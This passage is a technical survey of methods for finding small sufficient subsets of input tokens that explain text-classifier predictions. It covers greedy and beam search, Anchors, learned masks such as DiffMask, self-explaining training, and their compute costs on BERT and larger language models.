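1. Mask the token whose absence leaves the score highest, and repeat until every token is masked. Continue even if the score falls below the threshold, and record the order of deletion.
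2. Start from the fully masked text and restore tokens in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. The restored tokens are the first subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other tokens, until those tokens together no longer reach the threshold.

The first step takes n(n+1)/2 passes for the first subset and fewer for each later one, because fewer tokens are left.

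For an image of a handwritten 9, with a threshold of 0.7, Carter and colleagues completed the full sweep and found a set of pixels with a score of 0.704. This set was smaller than the one they would have found by stopping when the score first dropped below the threshold, which had a score of 0.700.

A full sweep still follows only one path through the subsets. In the satisfiability example, suppose the model's probability for the original label rises with the number of true clauses. The sweep then erases tokens 2 and 3 first and finds {1}. If instead every failed set has the same probability, the sweep breaks ties from left to right, so it erases token 1 first and returns the whole text.

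The result is the smallest sufficient subset on the path. Masking any one of its tokens takes the score below the threshold, because the sweep always makes the least damaging deletion and even that one took the score below it. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applies the method to models for programming tasks and describes each subset as having the minimum number of features, which the procedure doesn't guarantee.

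Repeating the search on the remaining words can recover a subset that the first sweep missed. In the five-word review, the first sweep returns {3,4,5}. With those words masked, the second returns "highly recommended", which is the smallest subset. But this works only if the subsets share no words. For example, a classifier might label "Highly recommended for everyone" as positive if either "highly recommended" or "recommended for everyone" is present. The sweep erases "highly" first and returns the other three words. Masking them leaves only "highly", which isn't enough, so the search never returns the two-word subset.

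For the beer reviews, Carter and colleagues compared their subsets with sets from LIME, leave-one-out and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. With the same number of words, the other methods' sets often scored far below the 0.85 threshold, and they needed significantly more words to reach it. Leave-one-out is the most informative comparison because it also masks words but doesn't rescore the remaining words after each deletion. The text models in this comparison were recurrent networks, not transformers.

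### Building a subset from single words

A search can also begin with no words and add the most useful one at each step. Carter and colleagues prefer deletion because it accounts better for interactions between words. In the five-word review, the model predicts "negative" from any single word when the other four are blank, so the first choice is a guess.

Forward greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement for a set of its size if adding a word never lowers the score and each word adds less when more words are already present. "Not bad" violates the second condition because "bad" helps only after "not" has been added. Carter and colleagues consider such assumptions inappropriate for learned models.

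Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, also build rules for predictions, but test each rule with random values in place of the unselected words. For text, an anchor is a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when the other words vary. The share of samples with the same label is its precision, so an anchor is a type of probabilistic sufficient subset. The search combines a beam with a bandit algorithm, which decides where to spend a limited number of trials:

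1. Start with the empty set and form candidates by adding one word.
2. Estimate each candidate's precision by sampling replacements for the other words. The bandit algorithm gives more samples to candidates when it is still unclear which are best.
3. Keep the best few candidates and extend each of them by another word.
4. Accept a candidate once its precision exceeds a target, such as 95%, with high statistical confidence. Among accepted candidates, prefer the one with the highest coverage, meaning the share of sampled texts to which the rule applies.

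Adding a word can't increase coverage, so the last step favours short rules, although it doesn't directly minimise the number of words.

Random sampling helps in the five-word review. Suppose each unselected word has a 50% chance of being blank. Keeping either "highly" or "recommended" alone preserves the label in 56% of samples, while keeping any one word of the second phrase preserves it in only 44%. The search therefore starts with a word from the first phrase, and adding the other word of that phrase raises precision to 100%, so even a beam of one finds the smallest subset.

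One forward pass is no longer enough to decide whether a candidate is sufficient. If the true precision is 95%, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of about two percentage points. The guarantee also covers only precision, so an accepted anchor may be longer than necessary.

### Swapping words in and out

Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, can undo earlier choices. It fixes the number of tokens to keep and tries to improve which ones they are. The supplement to their paper gives the details:

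1. Draw ten random sets of k tokens, one for each parallel run.
2. In each run, propose a new set by swapping a kept token for an erased one. If some run has already tested that set, continue swapping until the set is new.
3. Test the new set with one forward pass, and move to it only if its score is better.
4. Repeat until the ten runs have used 1,000 passes together, then return the best set found.

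To look for the smallest sufficient subset, one could run this search for k = 1, then k = 2, and so on until some set preserves the label. The five-word review has only ten pairs of words, and the search never tests one twice, so it must find {1,2}. On a long text, a sufficient set of size k may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

Hase and colleagues compared it with seven other methods, including LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients, on two transformer models and six text-classification datasets. Each method had about 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation, except the plain gradient, which needs only one of each. They measured sufficiency (confidence lost by keeping only the selected words) and comprehensiveness (confidence lost by removing them).

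The baseline was random search, which draws sets of the right size and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat it. Its largest lead over random search was 17 percentage points, on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Removing the words it chose lowered confidence by 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME. The paper's introduction includes a margin of up to 20.8 points in its sentence about random search, but that is the lead over LIME.

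On sufficiency, random search also beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points. Using a thousand passes to test the objective directly usually worked better than using them to estimate a score for each word. With only 250 passes for each number of kept words, the advantage was smaller, with search methods beating LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and losing in eight.

Anchors did worse than Parallel Local Search on both measures. But Anchors looks for words that preserve the label when the other words are randomly replaced, and this test removed the other words in one fixed way. The scores therefore don't show that Anchors fails at the task it was designed for.

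### Searching for the best ranking

A search can also optimise the order in which words disappear. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why researchers design methods to score words and then test them on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, when they could optimise those measures directly. They define both as averages over a complete ranking of the words. Let T_l be the l highest-ranked words in a text of L words, and let f be the probability of the predicted label:

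comprehensiveness = (1/(L+1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without T_l)]

sufficiency = (1/(L+1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(only T_l)]

Both sums run from l = 0 to L. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because removing its top words quickly lowers confidence and keeping only those words quickly restores it. Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Their beam search tries each word in first place, keeps the best partial rankings, then tries every remaining word in second place, and so on.

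They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with the same layout as BERT-base, using film-review sentences with an average of 19 words. SHAP, one of the methods in the comparison, averages a word's effect over different sets of other words. The last column gives the share of words that had to be removed, in ranked order, before the label flipped:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Words removed before flip |
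|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 39.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 54.5% |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 72.3% |

Beam search should do well on the scores it optimises, so the last column is stronger evidence because it wasn't part of the objective. It also gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest flipping subset, just under five words for a sentence of average length. For 26.4% of sentences, removing the word with the highest leave-one-out score flipped the label, so that word alone is a smallest flipping subset.

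Zhou and Shah also checked whether the rankings identified words they knew to be informative. They inserted words or sentences into reviews, made the label depend on the insertion, and retrained the model. Beam search, LIME and leave-one-out all identified single inserted words perfectly. When only one of the two classes had inserted sentences, beam search ranked 92% of the inserted words at the top and LIME 84%. When both classes had them, LIME ranked 72% at the top and beam search 67%. So a method that scored better on the two measures didn't always recover more of the words that determined the label.

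The best ranking also doesn't have to start with the smallest sufficient subset. In the five-word review, a ranking that starts "highly, recommended, worth" and one that starts "highly, worth, recommended" both reach the highest possible difference between the two scores, 1/6, but only the first has the smallest sufficient subset in its top two places. A ranking has to work for every number of removed words, while the subset problem needs only one good set.

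### Comparisons with exhaustive search

To measure the error of a search, researchers need the exact answer, and they rarely have it for models of BERT's size. Hase and colleagues computed it for BERT-base on the 500 shortest test inputs from the Stanford film-review sentences, where exhaustive search was feasible. According to their supplement, these were the results in percentage points:

| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
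|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | −0.91 | 56.29 |
| Parallel Local Search | −0.91 | 56.28 |
| Random search | −0.91 | 56.11 |
| LIME | 1.98 | 52.42 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 30.03 |

On inputs short enough for exhaustive search, Parallel Local Search is almost perfect, but so is random search. These inputs typically had ten or fewer tokens. Ten tokens have at most 252 subsets of any one size, and each search had 1,000 passes, so Parallel Local Search could test every candidate. The result is little evidence of how well it works on longer texts. Documents in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, have about 280 tokens, and there are about 1.5 × 10^23 ways to keep 14 of them. Scores on FEVER were still improving after 1,000 passes, so the search hadn't reached the optimum.

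In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) compared beam search with exhaustive search over rankings because the best achievable score varies between models. The highest possible comprehensiveness averaged about 0.3 for one model and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best for the first and poor for the second. They therefore rescaled each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach.

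To compute the exact limits, they used reviews and sentences of up to 12 words, with median lengths of five and eight words. Their classifiers were based on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and a smaller version of BERT. With a beam size of five, the rescaled scores ranked the models and explanation methods almost exactly as the exact limits did. This is encouraging, but two searches can rank methods the same way even if one consistently misses the optimum by a little.

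For longer texts, Edin and colleagues doubled the beam width until the limits stopped changing for two doublings in a row. A width of five was enough on most datasets, but the classifier for news articles needed 1,000. The news articles had a median of 37 words, while the Yelp reviews had 52 and needed a width of only five, so length doesn't explain the difference. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in the news articles matter only when several are removed together, but they haven't tested this.

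A result can stay the same as the beam widens and still not be the smallest subset. Suppose a review contains a four-word phrase followed by a five-word phrase, and either is enough for a positive label. If the search resolves ties from left to right, beams of one, two and four all delete at least one word of the first phrase in every candidate, so they return the five-word phrase instead of the shorter one.

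Zhou and Shah do not compare their results with an exact solution, and they consider exhaustive search impossible at an average length of 19 words. This is true of a search that lists all of the roughly 1.2 × 10^17 rankings. But their score for a ranking depends only on which words come before each point in it, so the search can run the model once on each of the 524,288 subsets and calculate the best ranking from the stored results. At the speed assumed earlier for BERT-base, the runs would take about 17 seconds, so an exact comparison was feasible for a typical sentence in their data.

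The difference between the two scores averaged 0.697 with greedy search, which is a beam of one, and 0.720 with a beam of 100. The optimum must be at least as high as the best result found, so greedy search fell short of it by at least 0.023 on average. Most of the improvement came from widening the beam to ten, but we can't tell from this how much a beam wider than 100 would add.

Beam search can often miss the optimum in a related problem. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) looks for logical combinations of concepts that describe what activates a unit in an image network. In one setting with the DenseNet network, 33% of the explanations from beam search were not optimal. The rate for subsets of words could be higher or lower, because the candidates and the objective differ.

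Greedy methods are also used for newer multimodal models. *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) selects a limited number of visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image. It describes exhaustive search as infeasible, so it repeatedly adds the token that most improves performance on a set of questions. To reduce the number of passes through the model, it can test the candidates at each step on a random sample of the questions. The estimated gains are correct on average, but the token with the highest estimate may not be the best. The method looks for tokens that work for many questions, so its results don't measure how close greedy search comes to the smallest subset for one prediction.

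None of these comparisons on language models measures how many tokens a search keeps beyond the smallest sufficient subset. Exhaustive search can measure this excess when the result is short. If greedy elimination reduces a 40-token text to six tokens, testing all 760,099 sets of up to five tokens takes about 52 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. If none of them preserves the label, six is the minimum. If the search leaves 20 tokens, the same check would cover hundreds of billions of smaller sets.

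## Can a mask be learned instead of searched for?

Greedy and beam search start from scratch on every text and run the model on every candidate. A researcher can instead write the choice of tokens as a mask, with a 1 for each kept token and a 0 for each erased one, and improve the mask by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The researcher can optimise a separate mask for each text, or train one network on many texts to predict masks for new ones. Researchers call the second option amortisation because it spreads one large training computation over all later explanations.

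### Rewarding a network for erasing few words

Li and colleagues trained a network of this kind to look for the smallest flipping subsets of hotel reviews. For each word, it takes the classifier's internal representation and outputs a probability of erasing the word. The classifier stays fixed while training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random decision to keep or erase each word, using the current probabilities.
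2. Run the classifier on the remaining words.
3. Give a reward of 1/|D| if the label has changed, where |D| is the number of erased words, and 0 if it hasn't.
4. Subtract a fixed penalty for every place within a sentence where a kept word is next to an erased one.
5. Adjust the network to make decisions with a high reward more likely.

The penalty favors whole phrases over scattered words, so the set with the highest reward isn't always the smallest. Suppose the penalty is 0.05, and erasing either three separate words or a block of five flips the label. In the middle of a sentence, the three words create six boundaries, for a reward of 1/3 − 0.30 = 0.03. The block creates only two, for a reward of 1/5 − 0.10 = 0.10. The reward also rises very little when a long set is shortened. Erasing one word instead of two raises 1/|D| by 0.5, but erasing ten instead of eleven raises it by only 0.009.

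The label and the number of erased words change in jumps, so ordinary gradients can't guide the last step. Li and colleagues use an estimate known as REINFORCE:

∇J ≈ (R − b) × ∇ log π(z)

Here J is the expected reward, R is the reward for the sampled decisions z, and π(z) is the probability that the network makes those decisions. The baseline b is a guess at the reward. The estimate is correct on average, but a single sample can be far off.

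For example, suppose two erased words already flip the label, and the network has a 50% chance of also erasing a third, unnecessary word. Without the boundary penalty, the reward is 1/3 if it erases the third word and 1/2 if it doesn't. With no baseline, the gradient estimate for the log odds of erasing that word is +0.17 when the word is erased and −0.25 when it is kept. The average, −0.04, correctly makes erasing the word less likely, but half the samples push the network the wrong way. Subtracting the average reward, 5/12, as a baseline makes both estimates −0.04.

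A 120-word review requires 120 decisions about whether to erase a word, but there is only one reward for all of them. If the label flips, every erased word gets credit, including those that made no difference. Li and colleagues trained another network to predict the baseline for each review. This reduces the variance of the estimate without biasing it, but it can't identify which of the erased words flipped the label. Li and colleagues illustrate their results with sample reviews and don't compare them with exact search.

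### Differentiable Masking

Differentiable Masking, or DiffMask, is the method that De Cao and colleagues developed to get a separate training signal for each token. It looks for a small sufficient subset in these steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and store its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer.
2. At each layer up to a chosen depth, a small network uses a token's original vector and hidden state to vote on whether to keep it. One vote to erase is enough.
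3. Combine the votes into a gate z_i for each token, and replace the token's vector x_i with z_i x_i + (1 − z_i) b. The replacement vector b is learned during training.
4. Run the model again on the masked text and measure the divergence D between its new and original predictions.
5. Update the small networks and b to erase more tokens while keeping D within a tolerance m.

The model under study stays fixed throughout. Because gradient descent can't easily enforce a limit on D, De Cao and colleagues use Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the limit into a price:

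max over λ, min over masks and b: Σ [kept tokens + λ(D − m)]

The sum covers all training texts, and λ is the amount each unit of divergence adds to the objective. Training raises λ when the divergence is above m and lowers it when the divergence is below m. The researcher still has to choose m, which was 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. If the model was originally almost certain of a label, a divergence of 0.5 means that masking lowers the label's probability to about 0.61.

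The original problem limits the divergence for every text, but a single λ for the whole dataset controls only the average. Suppose λ is 10, and erasing everything produces a divergence of 1 on each of two texts. One text needs five tokens to bring the divergence down to 0 and the other needs twelve, and keeping fewer doesn't reduce it at all. For the first text, keeping five tokens gives a loss of 5, which is less than the 10 for erasing everything. For the second, keeping twelve gives a loss of 12, so the mask with the lowest loss erases the whole text and exceeds the divergence limit.

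### Gates that can be exactly zero

The number of kept tokens also changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. De Cao and colleagues therefore make the gates random and minimise the expected number that aren't zero. They sample each gate from the Hard Concrete distribution:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

z = min(1, max(0, s(r − l) + l))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and γ is the output of the small network. The settings are τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1. The paper's appendix swaps l and r in the second formula, which would reverse the gates.

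The first formula gives a number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. The second stretches this range to between −0.2 and 1, then sets negative values to 0. With γ = 0, for example, u = 0.3 gives a gate of exactly 0, u = 0.45 gives 0.12 and u = 0.9 gives almost 1. With these settings, the probability that a gate isn't zero is σ(γ + 0.32), which is 58% for γ = 0 and 6% for γ = −3. This probability changes smoothly with γ, so gradient descent can reduce it.

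Exact zeros matter because even a gate of 0.01 lets some of the token's vector through, and later layers could amplify it. When a gate is between 0 and 1, backpropagation computes how a small change in it would affect the divergence. Each token then gets its own signal, whereas REINFORCE gives all tokens the same reward. After training, a token's score is the probability that its gate isn't zero.

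### How often does a learned mask match exact search?

De Cao and colleagues compared their gates with exact search on the small recurrent sentiment classifier, using sentences short enough to search exactly. They optimised the gate settings separately for each sentence, without amortisation. They also ran REINFORCE on individual sentences, with a moving average of past rewards as the baseline, so the comparison does not test the network that Li and colleagues trained.

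| Measure | DiffMask | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an optimal subset | 32.67% | 8.83% |
| Precision | 81.26% | 74.69% |
| Recall | 85.89% | 80.82% |
| F1 | 80.75% | 73.57% |
| Tokens kept | 30.58% | 33.13% |

Precision is the share of the mask's tokens that are also in the exact solution, and recall is the share of the exact solution's tokens that the mask keeps. The paper's text rounds the F1 score for REINFORCE to 75%, but its table lists 73.57%.

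DiffMask finds an optimal subset almost four times as often as REINFORCE, and its masks overlap heavily with the exact solutions. But it misses the optimum in two out of three sentences, even though the test used a one-layer classifier and sentences of at most 25 words. Longer texts have far more possible subsets, so its success rate on them is probably lower.

The overlap doesn't show how many of the other masks preserve the prediction. If the exact solution is "not bad" and the mask keeps only "bad", its precision is 100% and its F1 is 67%, but the label changes. A mask with one unnecessary word can have a similar F1 and still be sufficient, which makes it a usable, if slightly long, explanation.

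### Optimising a mask for one text on BERT

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) optimises a separate mask for each text on BERT-base. Each word gets a weight between 0 and 1, which blends its vector with that of the padding token, a filler that BERT learns to ignore. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the kept part of the text supports the label and the erased part doesn't. The optimisation also favours low weights overall and similar weights for neighbouring words.

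These goals don't lead to the smallest sufficient subset. In "Highly recommended, worth every penny", the hypothetical classifier predicts "positive" from either phrase. Keeping "highly recommended" is sufficient, but the erased part would still contain "worth every penny". The mask must also keep one word of that phrase, so the shortest solution has three words, such as "highly recommended, worth".

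Brinner and Zarrieß tested what each goal contributes by removing its term in experiments on film reviews. Without the term for low weights, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.266, and the sufficiency score worsened from 0.028 to 0.120. Without the term for neighbouring words, comprehensiveness rose slightly to 0.535, but the score for agreement with passages people had marked fell from 0.163 to 0.091. Asking for coherent phrases therefore made the explanations more like human ones, but not clearly more faithful to the model.

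A mask weight of 0.4 neither erases a word nor keeps it, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Brinner and Zarrieß train a separate regression model to predict what share of the words to keep. *JoPA* (2024), which explains the output of large language models, avoids continuous masks because they need a cut-off. It searches directly for a binary mask, choosing the k prompt tokens whose joint removal changes the model's output probabilities the most.

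### One mask network for a whole dataset

For BERT, De Cao and colleagues amortise DiffMask by training the small networks once on the whole dataset. The networks can then predict a mask for a new text from the hidden states of a single forward pass. With BERT-base on the Stanford film-review sentences, the masks erased 46.3% of the input tokens, and the classifier's F1 score on the validation set rose from 37.9% to 38.3%.

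This shows that masking didn't harm the classifier's overall performance. But F1 compares predictions with the correct labels, and this classifier is often wrong, so masking could change many predictions and leave the score about the same if the gains and losses cancelled out. The question-answering results are more direct because they measure how often the model's original answer stayed the same. On BERT-large, the larger of the two original models, it did so more than 90% of the time, even when the masks erased over 95% of the tokens. The masks can still fail on individual inputs.

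De Cao and colleagues also trained the sentiment masks five times from different random starting points. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is therefore fairly stable, although five networks can all keep the same unnecessary token.

The amortised version can erase a token only if the hidden states show that it is dispensable, so it doesn't aim for the smallest subset of each text. De Cao and colleagues consider this an advantage because it counters hindsight bias. When they optimised masks for hidden states on a single example, the method erased every state at every layer. It had learned a replacement vector just for that example, and the vector could produce the right prediction without the text. Sharing one vector across the dataset prevents this, because the same vector can't encode a different prediction for each text.

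### Training the classifier to explain itself

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train the classifier itself to produce a small sufficient subset, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs that share its hidden layers. One gives the usual label probabilities, and the other scores each token from 0 to 1. Tokens that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

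Each training step runs the network twice, once on the full text and once with the tokens outside the explanation replaced. The combined loss is:

L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card

- L_pred is the usual classification loss, which compares the prediction for the full text with the correct label.
- L_faith compares the prediction for the masked text with the label that the network gave the full text.
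- L_card adds up the numbers in the second output, so that the network selects fewer tokens.

The values that replace the unselected inputs during training depend on the type of sufficiency. They are mask tokens for baseline sufficiency and random tokens for probabilistic sufficiency. For robust sufficiency, an adversarial attack searches for values that are likely to change the label.

Bassan and colleagues tested the method with BERT-base on film reviews from IMDB and on the sentence pairs in SNLI. The table shows the average size of the explanations and how often they preserved the label when mask tokens replaced the rest:

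| Method | IMDB: tokens kept | IMDB: label preserved | SNLI: tokens kept | SNLI: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 28.96% | 98.05% | 39% | 95.88% |
| Carter and colleagues' search | 22.57% | 97.89% | 12.74% | 49.29% |
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.24% |

Training made the subsets much more reliable on SNLI, but not shorter. On IMDB, Carter and colleagues' backward search preserved the label almost as often with fewer tokens. That search uses its own replacement value and threshold to test subsets, so its low score on SNLI may come from a mismatch with the mask tokens used here. Anchors also searches for a different kind of sufficiency. With random tokens as replacements, sufficient subset training kept about half of each text and preserved the label in over 95% of cases on both datasets.

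Accuracy fell by between 0.32 percentage points (SNLI with mask tokens) and 0.89 (IMDB with mask tokens) across the four language experiments. The loss was greater on some image tasks, reaching 4.7 points on ImageNet.

The two search methods in the table were applied to ordinary classifiers, but sufficient subset training changes the classifier it explains, so it can't explain a model that is already deployed. A subset that is sufficient for the retrained network may not be sufficient for the original, even if both have nearly the same accuracy.

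Joint training also lets the network adapt to whatever subset it selects. It could learn to keep only a comma when the review is positive and only a full stop when it is negative, then read those marks as a code in the second pass. The loss would be low, although punctuation had nothing to do with the original decision. The published text examples contain sensible words such as "don't" and show no sign of this, but the three loss terms don't rule it out.

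The same risk exists in an older design for models that explain themselves, which *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes as the standard framework. An extractor network selects part of the text, and a predictor network classifies the text using only that part. The extractor samples a keep-or-erase decision for each token with Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation. Unlike this design, sufficient subset training uses a network that also classifies the full text, so it has an original prediction to preserve.

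### The weight that decides how much to keep

The weight ξ determines how strongly sufficient subset training favors short explanations. Raising it makes the subsets smaller, but they preserve the prediction less often. On images of handwritten digits, the explanation grew to 50% of the pixels as ξ approached zero. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to the random starting values, about half of which are above the cut-off of 0.5. When ξ is near zero, training leaves this arbitrary half nearly unchanged. The size of a learned explanation can therefore reflect the training settings as well as how much of the input is needed to preserve the prediction.

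Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, also criticise this kind of tuning. They say that mask learning with a separate sparsity term, including methods based on Hard Concrete gates, can be unstable and requires a new mask for each level of sparsity. Their own method learns one score per component and has no sparsity term. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
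2. Add the same constant to every score and apply the logistic function, choosing the constant so that the resulting gates add up to k.
3. Run the model with these gates and update the scores to reduce the loss on the task.

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of one gives gates of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of two gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate opens further as the budget grows, so one set of scores produces nested masks of every size.

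Arora and colleagues apply this to attention heads, neurons and other internal parts of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, rather than to input words. The same procedure could rank words, but a single ranking would have to work for every budget, like the rankings that Zhou and Shah search for, so it could also miss the smallest sufficient subset. The gates are also fractional during training, so a subset still has to be tested with the other words fully erased.

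### Predicting the effect of erasure in large language models

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use amortisation to explain text written by large language models. Their method, AT2, predicts how much erasing each part of the prompt would lower the probability of the model's response. It uses attention weights that the model already computed while writing the response. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three distances in the passage, while two others focused on apparently unrelated text.

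AT2 learns which heads to trust:

1. For each training example, erase random parts of the prompt and record the probability of the original response.
2. Add up the attention that each head gave to each part while the model wrote the response.
3. Learn one coefficient per head, so that the weighted sums of attention predict the effects of the erasures.

AT2 applies the learned coefficients to the attention weights for a new response, without further erasures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it performs about as well as methods that erase parts of every new prompt.

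AT2's prediction for a group of prompt parts is the sum of their scores, so it can't represent interactions such as the redundancy of "superb" and "excellent". This means that although AT2 can rank the parts with little compute, turning the ranking into a small sufficient subset still requires tests on the model.

### Checking and repairing a learned mask

A search tests its final subset on the classifier, but an amortised network outputs a mask without testing it, so readers can mistake the network's errors for properties of the classifier. If the mask keeps "the", a reader can't tell whether the classifier needs the word or the mask network failed to erase it.

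If the label changes when we run the model on the masked text, we can restore tokens in order of their scores until the label returns, which takes at most one pass per erased token. If the subset is sufficient, we can try to shrink it further by greedy elimination. For a 50-token text with eight tokens left, this takes at most 36 more passes, compared with up to 1,275 when starting from the full text.

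These repairs can make a subset sufficient or remove some unnecessary tokens, but they don't make it the smallest. If the mask keeps "worth every penny", for example, greedy elimination can't replace it with the shorter "highly recommended".

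## What do these methods cost on BERT and on larger language models?

The number of forward passes depends mainly on the method and the length of the text. The table compares a sentence of 25 tokens, a hotel review of 120 and a text of 512, the most that BERT-base accepts:

| Method | 25 tokens | 120 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 26 | 121 | 513 |
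| Greedy elimination | 325 | 7,260 | 131,328 |
| Beam of five, at most | 1,625 | 36,300 | 656,640 |
| All subsets | 33.6 million | 1.3 × 10^36 | 1.3 × 10^154 |

The count for the mask predictor leaves out its training and the second pass needed to check the mask. The beam search counts are upper limits, because the search starts from a single text and different candidates often lead to the same shorter text. For example, erasing word 1 and then word 2 leaves the same text as erasing them in the opposite order, so a search that stores its results needs to test that text only once.

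Feng and colleagues' gradient version of greedy elimination requires much less compute because each deletion takes only one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a text of 512 tokens takes the equivalent of about 1,500 forward passes instead of 131,328.

### From passes to seconds

By the earlier estimate, BERT-base needs about 170 million operations per token, and one processor performs 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, greedy elimination takes 0.014 seconds for 25 tokens, 1.5 seconds for 120 and just over two minutes for 512. The 512-token figure includes attention's pairwise token comparisons, which add about 11% at that length.

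The number of passes grows with n² and the time per pass with n, so the total time grows roughly with n³. Deleting tokens instead of masking them saves about a third of that time, because the text gets shorter as the search goes on.

A processor reaches this speed only if it handles many texts at once, which is called batching. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes predictions to a model's internal components, counts M/B successive runs, rounded up, for M removals in batches of B. The passes of leave-one-out are independent, so they could all run together on enough hardware. Greedy elimination has to finish each round to determine which token to erase before it can start the next. For a text of 512 tokens, greedy elimination takes 2,304 successive runs with batches of 64, and up to 512 even with unlimited processors.

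Caching (storing results for reuse) helps less on BERT because each token's internal vectors depend on the words on both sides of it. Erasing the last word, for example, changes the vectors of the first. A search can reuse the final output for a subset it has already tested, but it can't reuse the internal vectors to test a different subset.

Reusing outputs can still avoid many model calls when a method tests the same subsets repeatedly. *llmSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible sets of the other features. Without stored outputs, this takes on the order of n × 2^n calls for n features, or 839 million for 25 features. Storing them reduces the number to 2^n, which still grows exponentially but is 33.6 million for 25 features.

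*llmSHAP* also offers an approximation that needs fewer calls because it varies only the features inside a small sliding window. With 25 tokens and a five-token window that moves one token at a time, it needs 672 calls. But two synonyms that never share a window are never removed together, so both can score zero, as they do with leave-one-out.

### Measured times on BERT-base

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues timed several methods on BERT-base, with one A100 graphics processor and a limit of ten minutes per text. Similarity-Anchors is a version of Anchors that replaces words with similar ones. The last column gives the share of subsets that preserved the label when mask tokens replaced the other words:

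| Dataset and method | Average time | Runs over the limit | Tokens kept | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB: Anchors | 22.4 s | 20.1% | 1.1% | 39.6% |
| IMDB: Similarity-Anchors | 19.7 s | 12.3% | 1.2% | 23.4% |
| IMDB: Carter and colleagues' search | 14.9 s | 0% | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| IMDB: sufficient subset training | about 0.001 s | 0% | 29.0% | 98.1% |
| SNLI: Anchors | 94.8 s | 3.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
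| SNLI: Similarity-Anchors | 160.9 s | 9.8% | 18% | 33.9% |
| SNLI: Carter and colleagues' search | 23.1 s | 0% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| SNLI: sufficient subset training | about 0.001 s | 0% | 39% | 95.9% |

The 22.4-second average for Anchors on IMDB can't include the runs that hit the 600-second limit. Those are a fifth of all runs, so they alone would contribute 120 seconds to the average. Counting them at 600 seconds each makes the average at least 138 seconds.

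A fast search or a small subset is of little use if the subset doesn't preserve the prediction. On SNLI, Carter and colleagues' search succeeded about half the time, so it took 47 seconds of computing for each subset that worked. On IMDB, it took just over 15 seconds. Anchors is designed for probabilistic sufficiency. With random tokens as replacements, its subsets preserved the label 89.1% of the time on IMDB, about the same as those from Carter and colleagues' search, but only 35.2% of the time on SNLI.

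The number of passes doesn't fully explain these times. Sufficient subset training needs one pass, so its time implies that a forward pass takes roughly a millisecond. Carter and colleagues' search needs 325 passes to find a first subset in a 25-token sentence pair, and at most 2,925 if it continues until no tokens are left. At a millisecond each, 2,925 passes would take about three seconds, but the search took 23. It also took longer on SNLI than on IMDB, although film reviews are usually about ten times as long as SNLI pairs. The implementation probably accounts for much of the difference, so these times are a poor guide to how fast the algorithms could run.

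### When training pays for itself

The millisecond figure for sufficient subset training excludes training time. On IMDB, Bassan and colleagues took 4,974 seconds to train an ordinary classifier and 9,713 seconds to train a self-explaining one with mask tokens. Carter and colleagues' search could explain about 320 reviews in the extra 4,739 seconds. Training saves time for anyone who needs to explain more reviews than that and can accept a different classifier.

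The break-even point is later if we count the search for good training settings. Bassan and colleagues tried three learning rates for the ordinary classifier. For the self-explaining one, they tried each rate with five weights for the penalty on long explanations, for 15 combinations in total. If every run took as long as the final one, the break-even point would be nearly 8,800 reviews.

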